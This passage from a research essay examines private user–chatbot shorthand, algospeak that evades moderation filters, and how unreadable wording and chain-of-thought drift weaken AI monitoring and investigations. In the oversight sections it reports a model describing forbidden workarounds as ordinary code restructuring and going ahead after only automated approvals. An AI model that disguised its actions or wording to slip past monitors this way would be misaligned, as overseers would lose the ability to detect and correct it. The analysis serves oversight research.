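Different pairs of people in reference games settle on different labels, but the vocabulary in Lopez's survey was strikingly similar across users. Some users were upset to find elsewhere what they thought they had discovered with their own chatbot, and suspected that someone had copied it. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that words such as "resonance", "lattice" and "fractals" keep appearing in conversations with chatbots from different companies.

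Models can produce this kind of language without any user. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) had models talk to each other and used another model to sort each dialogue's progress into six phases, ending with a spiritual phase and one of "symbolic compression". Dialogues by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these last two phases within the first half and stayed there. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend to their own processing. Their descriptions of this state were more similar across companies than their descriptions in the control conditions.

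Much of this vocabulary seems to belong to the upper level of the CHAI model rather than to the lexicon for one partner. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half produced a persona of the expected kind without a long shared history. A user who has never seen the vocabulary elsewhere may still reasonably think that it grew out of a particular relationship.

Copying probably contributes too, since users read each other's posts and exchange seeds. Their posts may also end up in the training data of later models, which many persona-written manifestos state as an aim. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how quickly an invention can spread this way. In 2024 academics made up an eye condition and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, and chatbots later told users the condition was real. A symbol that began with one user and chatbot could similarly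 become part of how a model writes to everyone.

Even symbols that many people use may have no definition for outsiders to learn. Gizmodo cites a *Rolling Stone* report that the terms have no consistent application and serve as "atmospheric texture". A commenter on Lopez's post objected that it contains a close analysis of the texts but little about what the users believe. We can't tell which symbols have a definite meaning for a particular user and chatbot without asking the user.

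A user and a chatbot could still give a standard symbol a private meaning. For one user, the sign for fire might mean "carry on with yesterday's story". An overseer could test this by showing the symbol to a copy of the same model that lacks the user's history. If the copy responded the same way, the symbol's effect would not depend on their shared history.

### Logs of delusional conversations

Private logs include messages that people never meant to publish, but the people who donate them can still be unusual. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 users who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. After the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion, 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations remained.

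A Gemini model labelled the messages using 28 codes, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of 560 sampled judgements. None of the codes covers invented terms or ordinary words with a private meaning. The closest is "metaphysical themes", which includes talk of spirals, recursion, resonance and lattices.

This code appeared in all 19 logs and applied, on average, to 42% of a chatbot's messages and 19% of a user's. The difference is consistent with the models supplying much of the vocabulary, though longer chatbot messages would also have had more room for it. The code generally excludes single words outside a wider theme, so it would miss a term like "gentle".

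The summaries of individual logs describe something closer to private conventions. One user adopted the greeting "the wave is fleeting" to check that the chatbot was still the same one. Nothing in those words suggests their purpose, so they are as opaque as "the Tuesday thing". The expected reply would also be weak evidence that the chatbot was the same, since a different model could take it from stored notes, or a model with no history could respond as if it recognized the greeting.

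Another user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. A third worked with the chatbot on a physics framework the chatbot had created and named "Stillness Wave Theory". Moore and colleagues mention that participants used coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to another, but they don't count these messages or test whether outsiders could read them.

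Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people in the same project to estimate how one delusional message affects the chance of later ones. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than one chatbot turn. The effect of the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages took about two and a half of its turns to halve. On average, their accumulated effect roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional.

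These estimates describe patterns over time and can't establish cause. They also concern beliefs, and a user and chatbot can keep a belief while changing the words for it. But researchers could apply the same method to an invented term to see whether the user or the chatbot introduced it and which of them kept it in use.

Two other recent papers on harmful conversations have a similar gap, because neither measures how much of a user and chatbot's shared vocabulary a stranger could understand. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) classifies 185 first-hand and second-hand accounts by features such as the person's beliefs. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme, appearing in 46% of the cases with delusions. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 users to test whether current chatbots still behave in ways typical of delusional spirals, and finds that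 they do.

### How early wording persists

The largest relevant study of ordinary use, by Zhu and colleagues, covers 139,535 conversations by 7,955 people who used a public chatbot page between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share their chats. The researchers kept only conversations that opened with a request, and only users with more than three such conversations. They analysed the first message of each conversation, separating the task from the wording around it. In "please write a Python program", for example, "please" belongs to the wording.

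People kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new ways to ask. The study fits two formulas to the average number of types that regular users had tried after i conversations:

task types ≈ 0.645 · i + 0.898

wording types ≈ 1.004 · ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 conversations, there are about 14 types of task but only 3.5 types of wording. Users did not settle on a common wording, so each kept a recognizable style.

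People were much more likely to use an expression in later conversations if they had used it in their first five. Those who had used "please" early on used it in 29% of later conversations, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across the 13 expressions studied, early users' rate of later use was 5.7 to 49.4 times that of everyone else. For two comparison items, the letter "b" and a comma, it was only a little over twice as high. People whose early wording varied more also tended to keep using the service for longer.

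Zhu and colleagues call the effect of early wording "priming", but some people are more polite than others and would say "please" both early and late. The researchers tried to allow for this by giving each user a separate baseline in their statistical model. That doesn't fully solve the problem, because early use of "please" may be a sign of a polite person. Only an experiment that changed people's first conversations could show how much those conversations shape later ones.

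The study also looked at 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their first messages to GPT-4 differed more from their last messages to GPT-3.5 than those last messages differed from each other. If Dana also started phrasing things differently after an update, she might stop using her old shorthand even if the new model still understood it.

However, a personal style is usually easy for others to read. One user in the study gradually dropped "please" and began adding "simple words only" and a word limit to requests on different subjects. This saved effort, and any stranger could follow it. The analysis also leaves out everything after the first message, when Dana and the assistant agreed on the milder reminders. And the chats predate ChatGPT's ability to draw freely on past conversations, so users had less reason to expect a short name to work the next day.

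### What public examples leave out

Striking cases are much more likely to become public than ordinary ones. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) makes this point about reports of psychosis linked to chatbots, and adds that nobody has counted the heavy users who come to no apparent harm. *Speaking to No One* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure doesn't measure how many people share a private vocabulary with a chatbot, since most of the users in Lopez's survey did not appear psychotic and people can develop work shorthand without such signs.

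Public posts could mislead readers about which private vocabularies are common, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, of every 10,000 users, 10 develop a vocabulary of mystical symbols and half of them post it. Another 1,000 develop shorthand for work, but only one in 10,000 of them posts it. Work shorthand would be a hundred times as common, yet public posts would contain fifty mystical vocabularies for each example of work shorthand.

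Dana has little reason to publish her messages, which contain information about her clients. Even an overseer with permission to search her log might miss the shorthand, because a phrase like "the Tuesday thing, but gentle" contains no unfamiliar words, whereas alchemical triangles are easy to spot. To find conventions like this, researchers would need to get logs from ordinary work, ask users what their phrases meant, and compare the answers with what outsiders understood.

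## Coded words that change under content moderation

Researchers can collect some kinds of coded language from public posts, without asking for private logs. *Algospeak* means altering or replacing words so that a platform's automated moderation won't act on a post. On TikTok, for example, people write "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill". People use algospeak because they think a program is scanning their posts, whereas they use most internet slang to show that they belong to a group or simply for fun. They change their algospeak when they think the program can detect the current version.

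### From "harmony" to "river crab"

When a platform filters a word, users replace it with another. The replacement spreads until most regular users know it, and by then the people who run the filter usually know it too. They filter the replacement, and users need a new one.

In 2004, China's Communist Party leadership made a "harmonious society" an official goal. According to China Media Project, internet users were soon saying that a deleted post had been "harmonized". Later they also called it "river-crabbed", because the Chinese for "river crab" (héxiè) differs from "harmony" (héxié) only in tone. WordDisk's *River crab (Internet slang)* reports that some people then replaced "river crab" with "aquatic product".

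Accounts differ about why users replaced "harmonized" with "river-crabbed". WordDisk's article says that censors had begun to block the word "harmonious", while Internet Monitor's *The Chinese Language as a Weapon* describes the change as a precaution. Both could be true, on different websites. If some users switched only as a precaution, a word can go out of use before any filter blocks it.

The authorities eventually shifted their attention from particular words to the ways people made them. In July 2022, the microblogging platform Weibo said it would act against "inappropriate content" written with homophones or emoji (The World of Chinese, *Getting Mouthy*, 2022). On 11 October 2024, China's internet regulator and education ministry announced a wider campaign. Their notice lists distorted sounds, written forms and meanings, as well as invented jargon and obscure expressions (reproduced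 in Language Log, *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*).

Many users blamed the filters for the language the campaign was meant to remove. China Digital Times translated some of their comments, including "There are too many 'sensitive words,' so we use homophones instead." Within days, many of the comments had disappeared. The site chose which comments to translate, so the translations don't show how common this view was. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on 'unauthorized' use of language* cites experts who saw the campaign as an attempt to curb young people's slang and abbreviations. Some of that slang would probably exist without censorship.

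Code words can also survive after people stop needing them. In *Dodging the algorithm*, a 2026 opinion piece in the student newspaper The DePaulia, the writer admits to using algospeak without noticing and says "unalive" has entered everyday conversation.

### Why people use it

Many people use algospeak to protect posts that they believe break no rules. For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed 19 creators in June and July 2022. They found that creators use algospeak to avoid unjust penalties when they post about harmless subjects that TikTok seems not to want. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, wrote the word "harassment" in a video, and TikTok removed the video as harassment or bullying. A sex educator lost a video that contained an anatomical diagram. Another creator reported that TikTok had taken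 down a video for using the word "lesbian".

The creators disagreed about how closely TikTok was monitoring what they said. When the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, some people used a substitute for the word "abortion". One creator had been discussing abortion rights openly and was surprised that others thought they needed a code.

The researchers found these creators by searching for 70 known coded expressions, and 19 of the 198 people they contacted took part. All 19 therefore already used algospeak, and those with a complaint may have been more willing to talk. A TikTok spokeswoman has said users' fears are misplaced, since many popular videos discuss subjects related to sex.

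Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed a broader group of 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. In the survey, 12.8% said TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1% believed it had limited how many people saw a post. On average, respondents leaned towards thinking TikTok's algorithm censored sex education, politics and posts about minority experiences, though they didn't think the rules prohibited these subjects. The lean was slight for politics, where men, women and nonbinary people averaged between 3.09 and 3.25 on a scale where 3 was neutral.

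These beliefs did not depend closely on personal experience. Nonbinary respondents were more convinced than men that TikTok censored posts about social justice, yet none reported losing such a post. Ungless and colleagues suggest that people also form their views from what they see on the platform and from other users' stories. If so, people could replace a word just because they heard a rumour that it is filtered.

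In an interview with Yates, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun argued that this kind of moderation most affects people who are already marginalized. The survey supports this only in part. People with disabilities reported more removals than others, even when the analysis accounted for whether they had posted on controversial topics. Trans respondents did not report reliably more removals, but there were only 20 of them. The survey also used the word "censorship", which may have encouraged complaints.

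### The trade-off between meaning and detection

A writer trying to get a message past a moderation filter has to disguise it enough to avoid detection, but not so much that readers can't understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) give a formal account of this problem in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They define algospeak as language whose surface form a speaker deliberately changes so that the intended audience can still recover the meaning but a fully automated moderation system is less likely to detect it.

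Let θ be the original text and d the amount of change, such as the number of altered words. The altered text is x. Understandability U and detectability D are then

U(d) = E[ S(θ, x) · P(a reader infers the meaning from x) ]

D(d) = E[ P(the detector flags x) ]

S(θ, x) is 1 if x still means the same as θ and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over the different ways of making that amount of change. The readers are people who share a certain background. Fillies and colleagues expect understanding to fall along an S-shaped curve:

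U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

At d = β, half of the readers understand the text. α determines how suddenly understanding drops around that point, and readers who share more background have a higher β. The paper calls the smallest change that leaves fewer than half of readers able to understand a text its *individual majority understandable modulation*, and the average of this over many texts the *majority understandable modulation*. A writer who wants to reach people without triggering the detector tries to maximize U(d) · (1 − D(d)).

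To test the theory, the researchers wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. They altered each sentence with seven strategies, such as abbreviations, emoji and code words, and applied each strategy at five levels, changing about 10% to 50% of the words. They gave the 700 altered texts to seven language models. In one task, the models judged whether a text was misinformation. In the other, they tried to restore the original words, and a reconstruction counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

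With code words, the models restored fewer than half of the original texts once the number of replacements reached 0.5 to 1.2, depending on the model. They flagged fewer than half of the texts as misinformation only once it reached 1.7 to 3.7. (The paper gives two figures for GPT-4o-mini's flagging, 2.7 and 3.7, but both are far above the 0.85 at which it could no longer restore most texts.) So the models could flag many texts that they couldn't decode, probably because the rest of the sentence was in plain English.

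The fitted curves for GPT-4o-mini also show that a writer gains little from code words that readers haven't learned. If understanding and flagging are independent, the share of texts that a reader understands and the detector misses never exceeds about 3%.

More alteration reliably reduced flagging in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and reduced understanding in 33. Simple respellings had little effect on either task. These results broadly support a trade-off between evading moderation and being understood, but they don't show where human readers would stop understanding, because no people took part. Restoring the exact word is also harder than getting the gist. A model that stops flagging a text isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the text may no longer spread misinformation if nobody can tell what it claims.

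The experiment also didn't compare readers with different backgrounds, although in the theory β depends on the reader's background. That comparison would be the most useful one for understanding private conventions.

### Eleven kinds of coded wording

A detector that relies on a list of known code words will miss new ones. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies the ways wording can hide a meaning, regardless of the subject or the writer's purpose. Its taxonomy has 11 classes, divided into 33 narrower types. In the paper's data, 14.8% of expressions belonged to several classes at once.

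Two annotators looked for coded expressions in 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, another social network. They found at least one in 44.8% of the texts, though the researchers had deliberately included many likely examples. Three language models then searched the same texts, with and without a description of the taxonomy in their instructions. The table gives the share of coded posts that GPT-5.4 flagged:

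| Kind of wording | Example | Posts | Without taxonomy | With taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | "dr*g" for "drug" | 151 | 80% | 94% |
| Similar sound | "not see" for "Nazi" | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| Shortening | "DV" for "domestic violence" | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Cipher or fixed rule | Pig Latin | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| Ordinary word or sign with a new meaning | "accountant" for "sex worker" | 128 | 56% | 71% |
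| New word built from familiar parts | "covidiot" | 56 | 52% | 82% |
| Alias | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | 29 | 62% | 100% |
| Euphemism or vague description | "passed away" for "died" | 135 | 65% | 76% |
| Metaphor or association | "snow" for "cocaine" | 45 | 73% | 93% |
| Emoji or symbol | A corn emoji for "porn" | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Another language or script | "muerte" for "death" | 10 | 40% | 80% |

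The taxonomy helped most with other languages, aliases and ciphers, where the share rose by 36 to 40 percentage points, although only 10 posts used other languages and 29 used aliases. Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 missed 29% of posts that gave an ordinary word or sign a new meaning, its worst result for any class. Dana's "gentle" would belong to this class. Her shorthand would probably be even harder to find, because the annotators could mark only codes they recognized.

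The figures measure whether the model flagged a post, not whether it interpreted the code correctly. They may also favor the taxonomy, because its classes define the rows. Across all posts, the taxonomy raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 78.5% to 84.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only one percentage point and DeepSeek V4's by three.

A second test used 800 Chinese restaurant and business reviews from the collection in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026). The taxonomy again helped all three models, but accuracy reached only 70% for GPT-5.4, 81% for Sonnet and 63% for DeepSeek.

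### What coded words cost readers

A detector told to look for more kinds of code also wrongly flags more ordinary language. With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 flagged 10% of the posts that contained no code, up from 6.7%. These errors matter most where codes are rare. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of US restaurants and found coded language in only 19 (0.35%).

GPT-5.4 found 77% of the coded English posts. A detector that did as well on 100,000 such reviews would find about 270 of the 350 coded ones and wrongly flag 9,965 others, so only about one flagged review in 38 would contain a code. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend using their method for initial screening and warn against automatic enforcement, partly because a coded word doesn't show that its writer meant harm.

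Readers who know that codes exist can also see one where there may be none. A Michigan Public commentary (2024) describes a Chinese blogger who asked how to clean a flask. The word for "flask" sounds like the name of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and censors removed the question because they suspected it was about getting rid of him. The blogger might have meant either the flask or Xi. People who know the language can have similar trouble. In the study by Wan and colleagues, one expression that looked like a code turned out to be Beijing dialect.

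Algospeak also makes it unclear whether an ordinary English word has its usual meaning. Some TikTok users write "cornucopia" for "homophobia", but others post videos about actual cornucopias. To tell which is meant, a reader has to look at the rest of the post, which a simple word filter can't do.

A reader who doesn't recognize a coded phrase can understand a text less well than if the phrase were missing, evidently because its literal meaning can mislead. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to predict each review's star rating. Its mean squared error was 0.52 for ordinary reviews and 0.68 for coded ones. When the researchers replaced the codes with their meanings, the error fell to 0.55. But for reviews with two to four stars, the model predicted ratings more accurately when they blanked out the code than when they left it in or translated it.

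Newcomers also don't know the words. *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs* quotes Erika Marzano, who works on building audiences at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Her team alters some spellings on TikTok but avoids substitute words, because these can be specific to one language, culture or group. Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages, so a word that only regular TikTok users understand would exclude much of its audience. Klug and colleagues find that algospeak helps creators avoid penalties but often makes it harder for them to make good content.

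### A code for the public and a code for two

Someone who uses algospeak usually wants as many people as possible to understand it, which limits how obscure it can be. Wan and colleagues note that funny or easily recognized codes spread most readily, but conceal less as they spread. The title of their paper comes from a code that students used to warn each other about restaurants. The Chinese for "not tasty", *bu hao chi*, sounds like *bao chi* when said quickly, and *bao chi* can be translated literally as "newspaper eat". A restaurant owner who relies on a translation program won't understand this, but a Chinese speaker can work it out and explain it to anyone.

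Public codes can also stay the same long enough for outsiders to learn them. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from Chinese teenagers' feeds and found 13 types of coded expression with stable meanings that the community recognized.

A private convention such as Dana's shorthand can become much more obscure than a public one without failing, because it needs to work for only one reader. As an invented example, suppose that in the formula for understandability α is 2 for everyone and β is 5 for her assistant but 1 for the general public. At d = 3, the assistant understands 98% of her messages and a member of the public understands 2%. If a TikTok creator's audience understood only 2% of the videos, the creator would soon choose clearer words.

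An outsider also gets more evidence about a public code. The earlier calculation about reading without a list of answers assumed that a description had a 10% chance of fitting each wrong meaning. With 1,000 possible meanings, one use of a phrase gave a reader a 1% chance of picking the right one. If the reader sees several uses, and each rules out wrong meanings independently, the chance rises quickly:

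| Independent uses | Chance of picking the right meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 95% |

A popular code appears in thousands of posts by different people on different subjects, so a reader can easily find four useful examples. Dana might write "gentle" to the agent every Tuesday for a year, but always about late invoices and often about the same clients. A reader could learn less from fifty nearly identical uses than from four varied ones, and might not learn from any of the fifty that there is an exception for clients who need more time.

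Public codes aren't always common, however. Of the 184 different coded expressions that Wan and colleagues found, 111 appeared only once, and some expressions were difficult even for the annotators. Most of the codes used sound or spelling, which gives a reader a clue that shorthand like "the Tuesday thing" doesn't.

The methods researchers use to find public codes would also miss many private ones. Wan and colleagues started with known examples, searched for more reviews that contained them, and added any new codes they found there. They acknowledge that this search can miss highly personal expressions. Their definition would exclude Dana's shorthand anyway, because they count language as coded only if the writer disguises the meaning on purpose.

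People replace algospeak terms when they think a filter has learned them, whereas private shorthand like Dana's changes when the user and assistant need a name for a new job or find a shorter one for an old job. If Dana learned that an overseer was acting on particular phrases in her log, she might start changing them to keep the overseer from understanding them.

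## What unreadable shorthand does to oversight

Shorthand can mislead an overseer even when nobody is trying to hide anything. The harm depends on the overseer's task. Someone who screens thousands of conversations can often manage with a rough idea of what people meant, while someone who has to decide whether Dana approved a particular email needs the exact meaning.

### Screening many conversations

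Nobody can read every conversation a popular assistant has, so a program called a *monitor* reads them first and flags some for human review. Suppose an office manager and an assistant use "spring clean" for deleting duplicate files, and over several months the phrase comes to include deleting customers' complaints. A monitor that reads "spring clean before Thursday, please" will probably let it through. Shorthand can also cause false alarms. If Dana called writing off a debt "burying" the client, a monitor might flag "bury the Hendersons", and a reviewer would have to search the log to learn that she meant writing off an invoice.

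In an example with invented rates, 100 of 10,000 sessions contain a harmful instruction. The monitor catches 90% of harmful instructions in plain wording but only 40% of those in shorthand, and it wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions. To catch 90% of the harmful instructions in shorthand, it would have to flag 10% of harmless sessions.

| Sessions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total reviews |
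|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in plain wording | 90 | 10 | 198 | 288 |
| One fifth in shorthand | 80 | 20 | 198 | 278 |
| All in shorthand | 40 | 60 | 198 | 238 |
| All in shorthand, more suspicious monitor | 90 | 10 | 990 | 1,080 |

When a fifth of the sessions use shorthand, the monitor still catches 80% of the harmful instructions overall, but 12 of the 20 it misses come from that fifth. When every session uses shorthand, reviewers receive fewer flags than they did with plain wording, and a manager who only counted flags might think users were behaving better.

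The more suspicious monitor solves the problem of missed instructions but creates much more work for reviewers. If a reviewer needs 10 minutes for a plain session and 30 for one with shorthand, total review time rises from 48 hours to 540.

Nobody has measured the real rates for private shorthand, and the tests on algospeak covered only public codes.

### Investigating one incident

An investigator has fewer messages to read and more time for each. A good precedent is *UK government bonds* (2025), a decision in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to interpret private chats between two bond traders, one at Citi and the other at Deutsche Bank. In 2012 and early 2013 they told each other what they planned to bid or charge for government bonds, although their banks were competitors. The CMA fined Citi £13.5 million, while Deutsche Bank had immunity because it had reported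 the conduct.

The messages were full of jargon, abbreviations and shorthand. In "maybe 20 for my first 20", the first number is a price and the second means £20 million of bonds. The Citi trader said he would bid for another £50 million "somewhere in a black hole". That meant a very low price, and he soon gave the figure, 60 cents below the reference price.

When a chat was unclear, the CMA could ask the traders, who remembered most of what they had meant. But their memories differed about one chat from July 2012, in which the Citi trader wrote that he had sold some of a product at 39.5 and 40.5 and was aiming for 42. He later thought the product was an exchange of one bond for another, but wasn't certain which of two exchanges it was. The Deutsche Bank trader remembered a five-year bond combined with an interest-rate swap.

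The regulator never established who was right. It concluded that the two had understood each other at the time, which was enough to show they had shared prices. An investigator who needed to know which product they meant would not have been able to find out.

The traders also had reasons to play down what they had written. The Citi trader said some of his stated bids were hypothetical, but the CMA gave more weight to the natural reading of the messages in context. Relying on the natural reading works for "i'm bidding 80 and 75", but it would work badly for "gentle", because the natural reading of that word is wrong.

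The regulator also had advantages that someone investigating Dana's emails might lack. Much of the traders' vocabulary was common in their industry, so others could help interpret it. The regulator could interview both people involved, but Dana's assistant might be running on a different model by the time anyone questioned it, and any model can invent a plausible explanation.

People who already know the vocabulary could interpret it for an overseer, but they may not be independent. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, fined Barclays £284 million over its currency trading (*Final Notice*, 2015). According to Financial Reporter's *FCA fines Barclays record £284m*, the bank had relied mainly on the currency business itself to spot risks. The business missed obvious risks, and some of its managers knew about the misconduct or took part in it.

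### Deciding who authorised an action

To authorise something, a person must have the right to approve it, approve it beforehand, and understand what they are approving. Shorthand makes it hard to establish whether they understood.

Suppose in June the assistant also starts skipping clients who dispute their bills. Dana doesn't notice and keeps typing "gentle" every week. In September one of those clients goes bankrupt, and the studio loses the money. The log shows that she sent the instruction before the emails each time, but not whether she meant it to cover disputed bills. An overseer who relies on the March definition would blame the assistant, while one who relies on three months of practice would say that Dana had accepted the change. She may never have thought about it, in which case there is no decision for an overseer to find.

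Her business partner could create a similar problem by copying "gentle" from an old message. The partner has the right to instruct the assistant, but a partner who doesn't know that "gentle" makes it skip two clients hasn't decided to skip them.

Authorisation is hard to judge even in plain language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a monitor model answers questions about what another model did during a task. In a test about asking for consent, long reasoning from an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, twice confused the monitor. It lost track of whether approval had come before the code ran, and of whether saving a draft counted as the upload that needed approval. Two mistakes are too few to estimate an error rate, but neither involved any private vocabulary.

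A reply in the log may not be an approval. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

### Handing the work to someone else

Someone who takes over the assistant's work has to know how to handle new cases. In August, Dana's business partner could see from the sent mail that two clients never get a reminder in the weeks when Dana asks for the gentle version. The two might be the clients who asked for more time, the oldest clients, or the ones with the smallest debts. The old emails fit all three explanations, but each would lead to a different decision when a new client asks for an extension.

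The partner could then send a reminder to someone Dana had promised more time. Or the partner might wrongly assume the two missing letters were an oversight and correct it.

### Looking for the meaning in the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. If the assistant explained "gentle" there, an overseer with access could read the definition. But the reasoning may be unreadable or may not mention the definition.

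Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate reasoning from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text a user could easily follow. They tested five models on difficult problems and counted only correct answers. Average legibility scores were between 97% and 99.9% of the maximum. This is good evidence that those models reasoned in understandable language, but the rating would be a poor test for shorthand. "Send the gentle version" would probably get full marks because it is easy to follow, even though an outsider may not know what the gentle version is. A separate score for missing steps might reveal that gap if the rater realised something was missing.

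Newer models give less reason for confidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published and finds that all three reported growing difficulties. In one report on its agents' behaviour, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from their reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

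When OpenAI tested the models without telling them to evade monitoring, monitors learned less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. Wording played a smaller part. On some programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described it as getting around a restriction.

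Training can also change the language itself. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied training that rewards only correct final answers. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the correct answer, the training tries to increase

π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

where π is the probability the model assigns and the sum covers every possible z. Any reasoning that leads to y is equally good, whether or not a person could read it. Sullivan and Koller prove that this puts no limit on how far a model can drift from human language, while training on a fixed set of worked examples does. They also prove that limiting the drift limits the best achievable reward. But their definition of drift includes changes in the answers, so this doesn't mean that reasoning has to become unreadable for a model to improve.

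They then trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on school mathematics problems. Three other models read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after training on answers alone than after training on worked examples. In one case, a model wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem was about the cost of grooming it. Qwen showed almost no difference, probably because it could already solve many of the problems.

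Copies of Llama or Gemma trained separately on answers alone were also worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained on worked examples. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each training run drifts in its own direction. Part of the gap may be due to copies writing alike after learning from the same worked examples.

Reasoning can also be hard to use because it skips steps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. They gave weaker models progressively more of each piece, starting from the beginning, and checked whether those models could finish the problem, much like taking over half-finished work. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for how much it helped the weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and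 first for helpfulness, so a capable model's reasoning can still be useful to others.

All of this concerns habits that a model acquires in training and brings to every user. A developer can study them once for each version of the model and publish translations. Dana's shorthand develops after the model's release and differs from other users' shorthand, so the developer would have to study it separately. But Dana had to make herself understood to the assistant, and she can explain what she meant. Training on answers alone, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to understand the reasoning. Even a model that reasons in English could repeat "gentle" without explaining it.

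### Checking actions instead of words

Overseers don't have to decode every phrase. An assistant sends an email or deletes a file through a *tool call*, a structured command that means the same thing whoever the user is. If the assistant deletes a folder of complaints when told to "spring clean", the folder's name appears in the command. Most shorthand is probably as harmless as Dana's, and an overseer who investigated every odd phrase would needlessly spend time reading a lot of private business.

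OpenAI's tests partly support this approach. They indicate that many highly destructive actions are suspicious enough for a monitor to flag without reading any reasoning. But it is hard to tell from actions alone whether a model did poor work on purpose or by mistake. On average, monitors that could also read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the study by OpenAI researchers that introduced most of these tests, concluded that the same is true in practical settings.

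In the screening example, suppose 70% of the harmful sessions include an action that is suspicious by itself. If the same share applies to the 60 sessions that the monitor missed when everyone used shorthand, checking actions would catch 42 of them. In the other 18, the actions would look ordinary.

Actions can sometimes reveal a purpose too. In *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez & Ors v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), Britain's Upper Tribunal considered the case of three traders in Italian bond futures. The regulator accused them of placing large orders that they didn't intend to complete, to help smaller orders on the other side of the market go through. The traders accepted the records of what they had done but said their strategies were legitimate. According to the regulator, they had cancelled 98.5% of their large orders before any part was traded, compared with about 28% for other firms.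 The tribunal concluded that they had deliberately abused the market.

However, the regulator could cite 233 occasions and had a whole market for comparison, and the hearing still took 14 days. An overseer looking into one of Dana's Tuesdays would have no long pattern to cite and no other users who do "the Tuesday thing" for comparison.

Checking actions therefore works best for screening, as long as the harm is visible in what the assistant does. In an investigation, it can establish what happened but often not whether the assistant followed its instructions. Omissions are especially hard to catch because a letter the assistant never wrote leaves no tool call. Someone who checked Dana's four emails would find nothing wrong with them and no sign of whether two other clients should have received one.

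To judge whether an action was authorised, the overseer still has to know what the user meant, unless the user approved that specific action in plain words. In a handover, past actions are useful examples. Dana's partner could safely repeat many of them, but would still need to ask Dana about the first client who didn't fit those examples.

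## Privacy of conversations and access for auditors

When nobody can ask Dana what she meant, an overseer has to rely on her earlier conversations. To check a plainly worded request, the overseer usually needs only the message and a record of what the assistant did. To check "the Tuesday thing, but gentle", the overseer also needs the January instruction, the March exchange and the client list. These mention clients' debts and perhaps why they couldn't pay, and nobody had found anything in them that called for a review.

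The overseer doesn't know in advance which conversation contains the explanation, and may have to read most of what Dana wrote that spring to find it. In the invented screening example, the stricter monitor flagged 1,080 sessions, of which 990 were harmless. If reviewers had to read 20 earlier conversations for each flagged session, they would open 21,600 conversations, 19,800 of them to check sessions that were harmless.

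### Human review of flagged conversations

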